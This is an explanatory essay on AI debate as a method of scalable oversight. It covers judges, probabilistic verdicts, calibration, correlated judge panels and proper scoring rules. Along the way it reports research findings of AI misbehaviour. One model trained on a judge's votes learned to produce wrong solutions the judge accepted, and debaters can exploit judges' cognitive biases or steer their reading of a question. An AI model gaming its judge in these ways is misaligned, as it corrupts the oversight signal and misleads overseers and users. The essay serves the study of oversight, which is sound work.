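# Probabilistic verdicts and proper scoring rules for judges of AI debate

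## AI debate, its judge and two kinds of verdict

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for rival answers before a judge, who reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less than either debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of training by human feedback. People can reward only the good answers they recognise, and they may fail to recognise one from a system that understands the subject better than they do. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

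A binary verdict names one debater or answer as the winner without giving the margin, while a probabilistic verdict gives each answer a probability of being correct. The 2018 protocol uses binary verdicts, but several later experiments have collected probabilities.

### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the question of where to go on holiday. Both debaters see the question and commit to an answer. Alice picks Alaska and Bob picks Bali, though the rules also let them give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Once the statements run out or one debater resigns, the judge names a winner, following a plain-language instruction such as to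 choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The verdict determines the reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

Training repeats this game many times, typically with copies of one model on both sides, and reinforces the behavior that wins. After training, a deployed system can give its answer without a debate.

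A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, which is too many for the judge to check. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

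The judge in this mathematical version returns one bit, true or false. This binary verdict loses no information because the last question has a clear yes-or-no answer. A debate about holidays will rarely narrow to such a clear question, and the judge may well still be unsure at the end.

Experimenters have since changed the rules. The 2018 version doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, however, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they could count how often the judge chose the wrong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a second model agree or disagree with it. The judge decided whether the solution was correct, so the two rival answers were "correct" and "incorrect".

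### Why honesty might win

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice makes a false statement, Bob, who is as capable as she is, can win by exposing it. The judge only has to recognise the flaw once Bob has pointed it out.

If that holds, the game should reward honest argument at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could raise its reward by changing its own strategy alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It requires a debate protocol in which no dishonest answer earns a debater more at equilibrium than an honest one, and in which debaters with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium. The argument also depends heavily on the judge, because it must assume that human judgments reward correct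 answers reliably enough.

The evidence in the original proposal was slight. Its judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit in advance and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, though, and argument in words offers no such protection. (The classifier in fact produced a graded score for every digit. The experimenters kept only which of the two debaters' digits scored higher, so even there the binary verdict was a choice.)

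Results with human judges are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is a real gain, given that about half the judges began, by design, with a false general belief about the topic, but it is still not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's argument played on a cognitive bias. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in either story chose that side in 2 of 8 cases, while all other judges chose it in 119 of 188. Eight cases are too few to support a conclusion about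 the first group. The result for the other judges is harder to dismiss, because judges who can be swayed by such arguments may end up rewarding debaters for using them.

### What people use a verdict for

People use verdicts for three purposes, which are easy to confuse. The purposes differ in who holds the ground truth, the correct answer used to score the verdict.

A verdict can be an answer for a user who wants to know what to believe or do and has no ground truth to consult. In practice, this user often has less help than a debate would give. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation at deployment as one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent present.

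The judge's verdict can also be a training reward for the debaters, which was its original purpose. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the proposal, presents debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example from Google DeepMind. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice wins. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting 0.5 from each makes it zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy. The researchers deliberately kept the ground truth out of debate training, because a developer who had it would reward correct answers directly and would not need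 a judge.

In an experiment, researchers use verdicts to measure the judge's accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right. They know the correct answers and hide them from the judge. When judges state probabilities, researchers need a cut-off to decide which verdicts count as correct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) counts a verdict as correct when it gives the correct answer a probability above 50%.

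Judges' accuracy in debate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, in which one expert argues, unopposed, for an answer that may be right or wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced it, giving the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. In their experiment, human experts argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and the judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy. Some of debate's advantage may come from the weakness of the baseline, because a model forced to defend an answer it would reject is a poor adviser. Elasky and colleagues therefore used "open" consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer, and debate still did better in three of their five pairings of debater and judge.

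Training a model on a judge's verdicts can increase the model's reward while making the verdicts less reliable as answers. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model on the judge's votes with no critic present. The model's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers to measure accuracy against.

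### A debate that ends at 70%

Suppose a debate between answers A and B leaves the judge 70% sure that A is correct. This 70% is the judge's credence, which may differ from the probability the judge reports. A binary verdict would be "A", while an honest probabilistic verdict would be 70% for A and 30% for B.

If a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that A is right and a 30% chance that B is, naming A as the winner discards the 30%, and a user who reads only "A" cannot tell this verdict from one that the judge reached at 99%. A judge who reports a probability needs a reason to report it honestly, which a scoring rule (a formula that turns the reported probability and the correct answer into a score) can provide. The type of verdict also changes the debaters' incentives. If B's debater raises the judge's probability for B from 10% to 30%, the debater gets no reward under a binary verdict,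 but gets some if the reward depends on the probability.

Irving and colleagues considered graded scores in 2018, partly to offset any advantage of speaking first, but were unsure how to ask people for them. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to split 100% between the two answers at every turn of the debate. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge names a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. This also splits 100% between the answers, because "A, at 70%" leaves 30% for B.

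Some other numbers look like probabilities but need more careful interpretation. Carro and colleagues had judges pick a statement and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100, where 0 stood for "not at all confident". A judge with no idea which of two statements is true has a credence of 50% in each, yet could correctly enter 0 on that scale. The 0.75 that Alice receives from Kenton and colleagues is her share of eight binary votes. If a judge model had a credence of 70% in her answer and always voted for the side it considered more likely, she would receive all eight votes and the average would be 1. The average reflects how much the vote varies between samples, which need not match how likely the answer is to be correct.

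### Calibrated, accurate and informative

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, and a judge can have either without the other. For example, three judges might read the same ten debates, where the correct answer is A in five and B in the other five.

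| Judge | Verdict in every debate | Favoured answer correct | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% for A, 50% for B | no favourite | yes |
| Overconfident | 99% for the favoured answer | 9 of 10 | no |
| Well judged | 90% for the favoured answer | 9 of 10 | yes |

The undecided judge is perfectly calibrated, since A was correct in half of the debates, but is useless because the verdict would have been the same if the judge had read nothing. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated in the long run, and so is one who correctly predicts whether each day will be wet or dry. The first forecaster lacks what statisticians call sharpness or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that calibration is harder to achieve for more informative forecasts.

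The overconfident judge is better to have than the undecided one. LessWrong's *Calibration* entry describes someone with the same figures, 99% confident and right 90% of the time, as more accurate but less calibrated than a person who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The nine-point gap matters a great deal to a user who stakes something on the answer, because 99% confidence implies one error in a hundred and this judge makes one in ten. If the overconfident judge and the well-judged one favoured the same answers, binary verdicts would hide the problem entirely, because both judges would name the same ten winners and have the same accuracy.

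Ten debates can illustrate miscalibration but are far too few to establish it. A perfectly calibrated judge who gave 99% verdicts in ten debates would still get at least one wrong about 10% of the time. Researchers therefore have to collect many verdicts, group those with similar stated probabilities and compare each group with the ground truth. For the same reason, if B turns out to be correct in the debate that ended at 70% for A, this hardly counts against the judge, because a calibrated judge would be wrong in about three out of ten such debates.

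## What a probability tells the user that a winner does not

### When to act on a verdict

Suppose an AI model proposes a repair to some software, and two debaters argue over whether the repair is correct. Installing a correct repair gains the user 1 unit, installing a faulty one loses 9, and leaving the software alone gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the repair is correct, the expected value of installing it is

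p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 90%. In general, if acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, the threshold is L / (G + L).

One debate might leave the judge 55% confident that a repair is correct, and another might leave the judge 95% confident. The binary verdict is "correct" in both. If the probabilities are accurate, installing the first repair loses 3.5 units on average and installing the second gains 0.5, so the user should install only the second.

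The judge's track record doesn't help much if a user sees only winners. If half of the "correct" verdicts come at 55% and half at 95%, the judge is right on 75% of them, and installing every repair loses an average of 1.5 units per repair, so the user does best to install none. A user who sees the probabilities can install only the repairs rated 95% and gain 0.25 units per repair, averaged over all the repairs, including those not installed.

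The stakes determine how useful the probability is. When a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50% and the user needs only the winner. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a court that convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds a fixed number such as 95%. By the formula above, a 95% threshold treats a wrongful conviction as nineteen times as bad as a rightful one is good. A judge who knew the user's stakes could apply the threshold and answer only "install" or "don't install". That answer would be enough for this user, but not for another user with more to lose.

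The calculation also depends on the stated probability being accurate. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. At that accuracy, installing the repair loses 0.2 units on average.

### Which questions need another look

The user may also be able to pay for a check, such as an expert review. If the check is always accurate, a user who orders it installs the repair only when the repair is correct.

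| Probability that the repair is correct | Best expected value without a check | Expected value with a check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The check is most useful at the action threshold of 90%, not at 50%, where the judge is least certain. A user who can check only a few debates should choose those that end near the threshold. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes an existing method of this kind, Trust-or-Escalate, which uses a single model's confidence to decide when a case goes to a human reviewer.

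Abstaining takes less effort than checking. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest letting the judge ignore debates that look suspicious or uninformative. They also show how a running probability can save time within a debate. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater uses its strongest ones first, none of a debater's remaining arguments can carry more weight than the one it just made. The judge can therefore stop once the trailing debater has too few turns left to change the outcome.

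### Several judges, one transcript

Probabilities from several judges are easiest to combine as odds. A judge at 70% for A gives odds of 7 to 3. If two judges each start undecided, see separate evidence and reach 70%, the user multiplies the odds and gets 49 to 9, or 84.5%. If instead one judge is 95% sure of A and the other is 55% sure of B, their binary verdicts tie, but multiplying the odds gives about 94% for A.

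Multiplying is valid only if the judges' verdicts are independent given the correct answer. Judges who read the same transcript don't meet this condition. Dietrich and List explain why with the example of a defendant whom an outside observer knows to be guilty. If the first ten jurors vote "not guilty", the observer should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake.

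Suppose transcripts point to the correct answer 80% of the time, and 90% of the time each judge reads a transcript as an ideal reader would. A single judge is then right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If five such judges read the same transcript and all choose A, a user who treats them as independent raises the odds, 74/26, to the fifth power and concludes that A is 99.5% likely. In Dietrich and List's model, with both answers equally likely at the start, the correct figure is 80%. A user who relied on the 99.5% figure would install the software repair and lose 1 unit on average. More judges reduce the risk of misreading the transcript but can't make it more reliable, so a second debate that brought out new evidence would be more useful than a sixth judge.

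Even this model may overstate how reliable AI judges are, because it assumes that they misread the evidence independently. Kohli asked nine language models from seven model families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their votes had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%. Kohli estimates the number of effectively independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the estimate is about 2.2.

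The models were not judging debates, and the ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Still, there was a similar shortage of independent votes when the models did a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Researchers can avoid assuming that judges are independent by learning from labelled questions how often each pattern of verdicts is right. This takes many labels, because seven judges who each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns, many of them rare. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares full tables of patterns with simpler formulas that average or weight the judges' outputs. The simpler formulas had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The full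 table did better in a constructed case where the answer depended on how six judges' outputs interacted, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

### When a debate settles nothing

Some debates may end in stalemate because the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge who can express uncertainty will then stay near the prior, the probability held before the debate, instead of becoming confident in a wrong answer. A judge asked only for a winner must pick one even in a stalemate.

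Kovařík and Carey describe a type of question on which this can go well or badly. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of switches are on. The debaters reveal the switches one at a time and cannot lie about them. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's probability stays at 50% until the debaters reveal the last one. This is the graceful failure that Michael and colleagues want.

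Now suppose there are eleven switches, all of them on, but the judge believes that each had only a 1% chance of being on. After seeing the first one, the judge expects the other ten to be off and is 91% sure that the number of switches on is odd. After the second, the judge is 92% sure that it is even. Each new switch reverses the judge's confident answer, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Every step follows the rules of probability, but the prior fits the situation badly. Asking for a probability is therefore not enough to make the judge fail gracefully. The judge also needs a reasonable prior and a sense of how much the missing evidence could matter.

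The judge must also allow for the fact that debaters choose their evidence. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge instead treats each revealed fact as if it had turned up by chance. With a single adviser, this would be a serious mistake. With two debaters and independent pieces of evidence, the remaining error depends on how much the evidence left unsaid by each side differs in strength. If it is equally strong on both sides, the judge reaches the right probability. If one side has three strong points and the other has a hundred weak ones, a three-round debate will favour the first side too much. This can happen even when neither debater lies, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it.

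AI judges may sometimes change their answers when they should not. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance (p = .068). If it is real, the debates led Claude Sonnet 4 to abandon correct answers that it would have given from its prior alone.

### Where the prior comes from

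Experimenters usually fix the prior at 50/50. Michael and colleagues did so, and in 91% of their debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

In use, one answer may be right far more often than the other. When a judge assesses a solution proposed by a stronger model, as in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the natural prior is the share of that model's solutions that are correct. Suppose 90% of a model's software repairs are correct, which gives prior odds of 9 to 1. If a transcript would move an undecided judge to 70% for "correct", the user should be 95% confident that the repair is correct, which is above the threshold for installing it. If the transcript would instead move an undecided judge to 70% for "incorrect", the user should still be 79% confident that the repair is correct. Unless someone corrected for the prior, a judge trained on evenly balanced questions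 would choose "incorrect" in the second case, even though "correct" is more likely.

The prior should enter the calculation only once. If the judge has already allowed for the model's record, a user who multiplies by 9 counts that record twice. Michael and colleagues' judges gave a probability before the debaters wrote anything. Recording that probability lets a user divide out the judge's prior and substitute a better one.

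An even prior also makes trusting an adviser look more harmful than it may be in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Those consultants argued for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always agrees is right as often as the adviser, which would have been half of the time in this experiment but nine times in ten with an adviser who was right that often.

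### The case for naming a winner

Apart from the objection that honest credences may train debaters badly, there are two reasons to prefer a binary verdict. Naming a winner is easier than choosing between 70% and 80%, and a verdict of 73% may suggest more precision than the judge has. The judge could address this by reporting in coarse steps, such as 60%, 75% and 90%. If the judge's 95% verdicts have consistently been right only 88% of the time, the user can correct for this by reading 95% as 88%. Even a user who is told only the winner still has to estimate how likely the winner is to be right when weighing a loss of 9 against a gain of 1.

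One number can also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about what the question means, which is a harder problem. When Michael and colleagues asked debaters after their debates whether the official answer was correct, the debaters rated 10% of the questions as completely arguable. Under the experiment's rules, the answer marked by the question writer still counted as correct. An ordinary user's question has no such rule, and the right reading depends on why the user is asking.

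Suppose a question has two readings. The judge thinks the first is 60% likely to be what the user meant, and would give answer A a probability of 95% on that reading but 10% on the other. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. More evidence about the facts would barely help here, whereas asking the user what they meant would move the probability to 95% or 10%. A binary verdict of "A" leaves out the doubt about both the meaning and the facts, so it is better to report a probability for each reading. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could question the judge before committing to an answer, but warn that a debater might use this to push the judge towards a reading that goes against the judge's own interests.

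One can also keep the votes binary and collect many of them, as Kenton and colleagues did, but the share of votes can be far from the probability that the majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works out the ideal case of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When they split 8 to 6, the majority has 57% of the votes but an 84.5% chance of being right. Opposing votes cancel, so the remaining margin of two gives the same probability as the two agreeing judges at 70% in the earlier example.

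The same vote share can mean very different things depending on whether the votes are independent. If 100 independent advisers of this kind split 70 to 30, the majority is almost certainly right. But if the 100 votes come from judges who share a transcript, the majority can't be more reliable than the transcript, which was 80% reliable in the example above.

Raw votes could also mislead users. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A user who took this dissent as a warning would often reject a nearly certain answer. To convert vote shares into probabilities, researchers need past questions with known answers, so they can count how often the majority was right at each share.

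## How proper scoring rules reward an honest judge

A judge who is 70% sure of answer A can still report 60% or 95%, and nobody can check the report against the judge's credence. But an experimenter who knows the ground truth, or will learn it later, can score the judge with a formula that gives the honest number the highest score on average. Meteorologists developed such formulas in the 1950s to grade weather forecasts. By the 1970s they had spread to economics and psychology, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. They are easy to apply to debate, because a verdict of 70% for A is in effect a forecast that A has a 70% chance of being correct.

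### Which report earns the most

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions of proper and strictly proper scoring rules. If the judge's credence in A is q, the expected score of a report is q times its score when A is correct plus (1 − q) times its score when B is correct. A rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a better expected score than the honest report, q. It is strictly proper if, for every q, all other reports have a worse expected score.

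The most obvious formula fails this test. Suppose the experimenter simply pays the judge the probability that the report gave to the correct answer. A judge with a credence of 0.7 in A who reports r expects

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which keeps rising until r reaches 1. Honesty earns 0.58 on average and a claim of certainty earns 0.70. Even a judge who is only 51% sure of A would do best by reporting 100%.

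The Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. The same judge now expects

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

The 0.21 comes from the judge's real uncertainty, and no report can remove it. The other term is zero only when r is 0.7.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. The logarithm here is base 2, so scores are in bits. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative. The expected score is 0.7 log₂ r + 0.3 log₂(1 − r). Its slope is zero where 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), which again gives r = 0.7.

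| Report for A (credence 70%) | Probability of the correct answer (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Reporting 90% instead of 70% therefore costs the judge 0.22 bits under the log score. Subtracting one expected score from the other and collecting the terms shows where this number comes from:

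0.7 log₂(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.22.

Under the log score, the expected score a judge loses by reporting probabilities rᵢ instead of its credences qᵢ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any number of answers, it is the sum of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/rᵢ). To show that it is never negative, we use the fact that the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Substituting rᵢ/qᵢ for x and multiplying by qᵢ shows that the sum of qᵢ ln(rᵢ/qᵢ), which has the opposite sign to the divergence, is at most the sum of rᵢ − qᵢ. That sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The expected loss is therefore zero when the report matches the credences exactly and positive otherwise, so the log score is strictly proper.

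The two strictly proper rules penalize misreporting differently. Under the Brier score, a judge whose credence is 70% loses 0.04 in expectation by reporting either 50% or 90%. Under the log score, the same judge loses 0.12 bits in expectation by reporting 50% and 0.22 bits by reporting 90%.

### What accuracy alone rewards

The last column of the table scores the judge only on whether the favoured answer is correct, with half a point for a tie. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score. It is proper, because a judge who is 70% sure of A can't expect to score more than 0.70, and an honest report achieves that. It isn't strictly proper, because reporting 51%, 90% or 100% gives the same expected score. An experimenter who collects probabilities but rewards only accuracy therefore gives judges a reason to name the answer they think more likely, but no reason to report how confident they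 are.

For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the judge's credence is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores weighted by the credence. The judge does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at its actual credence. The upper edge of all these lines is a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under mild technical conditions, that a rule is strictly proper exactly when honest reports trace out this upper edge and it has no straight stretches. Under accuracy, the upper edge is a V with its tip at 50%. Each arm is a single straight line, so all reports on the same side of 50% have the same expected score.

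### Calibration and discrimination in one number

A strictly proper score also measures how good a judge's verdicts are, and the Brier score splits neatly into two parts. Take all the verdicts in which a judge stated the same confidence p in the favoured answer, and let f be the share of them in which that answer was correct. Their average Brier score is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². This rearranges to

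0.25 + (p − f)² − (f − 0.5)².

The 0.25 is the score of a judge who always reports 50%. The next term is the calibration error, the squared gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, and it makes the score worse. The last term is discrimination, which measures how far the judge's favourites do better than a coin toss, and it improves the score. For a judge who uses several confidence levels, each term is an average over all the verdicts. (When one answer is more common than the other, statisticians usually track the probability given to a fixed answer and measure discrimination from that answer's overall frequency.)

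The three judges from the earlier example, who each read the same ten debates, come out as follows.

| Judge | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Overconfident (99%, right 9 times in 10) | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.098 | −0.68 |
| Well judged (90%, right 9 times in 10) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.47 |

Both scores rank the judges as a user would want, but calibration alone does not. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across confidence bins, would be zero for the undecided judge. A judge rewarded for minimising ECE on evenly balanced questions could skip the debates and answer 50% every time.

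The overconfidence matters more under the log score than under the Brier score. It reduces the overconfident judge's advantage over the undecided one by about 39% under the log score and about 5% under the Brier score.

### Choosing between Brier and log

The disagreement comes from the extremes of the scale. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the log score has no lower limit. A judge who gives a wrong answer 99% scores −6.6 bits, and one who gives it 99.9% scores −10. The corresponding Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. If the judge's true credence is 99%, exaggerating it to 99.9% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, so the judge has very little incentive not to exaggerate.

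Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that connects this choice to the users of the verdict. In the earlier example, a user installs a software repair only when the probability that it is correct exceeds some threshold, which depends on the stakes. Almost any proper rule for two answers is equivalent to adding up the losses of many such users, who all rely on the judge's report but have different thresholds. The rules differ only in how much weight each threshold gets. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold of t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a user with a threshold of 99% counts for about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%. This favours the log score when a mistaken verdict could do great harm, and the Brier score when most users have moderate stakes.

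With an unlimited penalty, however, one careless report of 100% for a wrong answer gives the judge an average score of minus infinity, no matter how good its other verdicts were. The usual remedy is to clip reports, moving any outside a range such as 1% to 99% to the nearest end of the range before scoring them. A judge whose credence is inside the range still does best by reporting it honestly, but a judge that is 99.7% confident can no longer express that confidence in its scored report, which may matter to the user with the most at stake.

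Clipping the score instead of the report is a mistake. Suppose the experimenter caps the loss at 6.64 bits, the penalty for assigning 1% to the correct answer, but still gives a score of zero when the judge assigns it 100%. A judge who is 98% confident in an answer would then expect a score of −0.141 from honestly reporting 98% and −0.133 from reporting 100%, so the cap gives the judge a reason to exaggerate.

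With more than two answers, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them, while the log score looks only at the probability of the correct one. Say there are three answers and the first is correct. A judge who reported 50%, 50% and 0% has a Brier score of 0.50, and a judge who reported 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% has the better score of 0.45, despite giving the correct answer less. The log score ranks them the other way round. Someone who only wants to know how strongly the judge backed the truth will find the log score more natural. Someone who also cares whether the judge was led to believe in one particular falsehood may prefer the Brier score. (On this form of the Brier score, a two-answer verdict gets twice the figure used elsewhere here, which changes nothing about the incentives.)

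### A judge who also decides when to stop

Michael and colleagues used the log score with one addition. Their judges could end the debate after any round or ask for another, and each judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the final verdict gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without a charge for length, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps someone who knows less than the debaters. While judges were deciding, the screen showed them the score they would receive under each answer.

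The charge doesn't weaken the judge's incentive to make an honest final report. By the time the judge writes the report, t is fixed and the charge is the same whichever answer is correct, so it lowers the expected score of every possible report by the same amount. The expected score of an honest report therefore still exceeds that of a dishonest one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The charge does affect the decision to continue, because another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise the score by more than 0.05 bits. A judge who reasons consistently cannot expect new evidence to push the credence in a particular direction, because the judge would already have moved that way. The possible credences after the next round must therefore average out to the present one. Under a strictly proper rule, the judge's expected score is a strictly convex function of the credence,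 so its average over those possible credences is higher than its present value. The judge can therefore expect a better score whenever the evidence might change the credence at all. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call this increase the information gain. It is only what the judge expects, and a judge who misreads the debaters' arguments may end up with a worse score.

Michael and colleagues explain the choice of 0.05 using the example of a judge at 90% confidence, for whom a rise of only two points outweighs the penalty. An honest judge's expected log score is −0.469 at 90%, −0.436 at 91% and −0.402 at 92%. Reaching 92% therefore gains about 0.067 bits, which is more than the penalty, while reaching 91% gains only about 0.033.

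This comparison makes another round look more attractive than it usually is, because the judge can't count on moving up. If the next round is equally likely to move the judge from 90% to 97% or to 83%, the expected gain is 0.043 bits, which is less than the 0.05-bit charge, so the judge should stop. With 98% and 82% instead, the gain is 0.058 bits and the judge should continue. A rarer but larger surprise gives a larger expected gain. Suppose the opponent has a one-in-nine chance of exposing a flaw that drops the judge to 50%, and the judge otherwise rises to 95%. The average is still 90%, but the gain is 0.10 bits, twice the charge.

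At 50% the evidence has to be stronger because the curve is flatter in the middle. The judge needs to expect a move of slightly more than 13 points, up or down. At 99.5%, even a round certain to settle the question would gain only 0.045 bits, so the judge should always stop. All of these figures count only the gain from the next round, and a round that sets up a decisive reply can be worth more.

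In practice, the judges often stopped too early. Of the human debates they got wrong, they ended a quarter after a single round and another 8% immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of reading another round also discouraged judges from continuing, which their formula didn't account for. If so, the effective penalty for a round was higher than 0.05, and the formula could have used a smaller penalty or a larger reward for being right.

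### Paying for effort

A judge scored by a strictly proper rule gets its best expected score by reporting the credence it holds after the debate, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the judge will read the debate carefully. How strongly the rule rewards careful reading depends on the curve of an honest judge's expected score against its credence, specifically how sharply the curve bends and where.

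*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that most rewards effort when every score must lie between 0 and 1. The problem came from peer grading, where students predict the marks that teaching staff will give and need a reason to read each other's work properly. In the model, the forecaster either makes an effort and moves from a prior to a better-informed credence, or makes no effort and reports the prior. Under the best rule, the expected score for an honest report, plotted against the forecaster's credence, is a V with its tip at the prior.

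When the prior is 50%, as in most debate experiments, paying for accuracy alone has exactly this shape. Suppose that reading a debate would leave a judge 70% sure of one answer or the other. If the experimenter pays for accuracy, reading raises the judge's expected score from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. If the experimenter pays one minus the Brier score, reading raises it from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of 0.04. A judge who needs an expected gain of at least 0.1 to make reading worth the effort would therefore read only under the accuracy payment.

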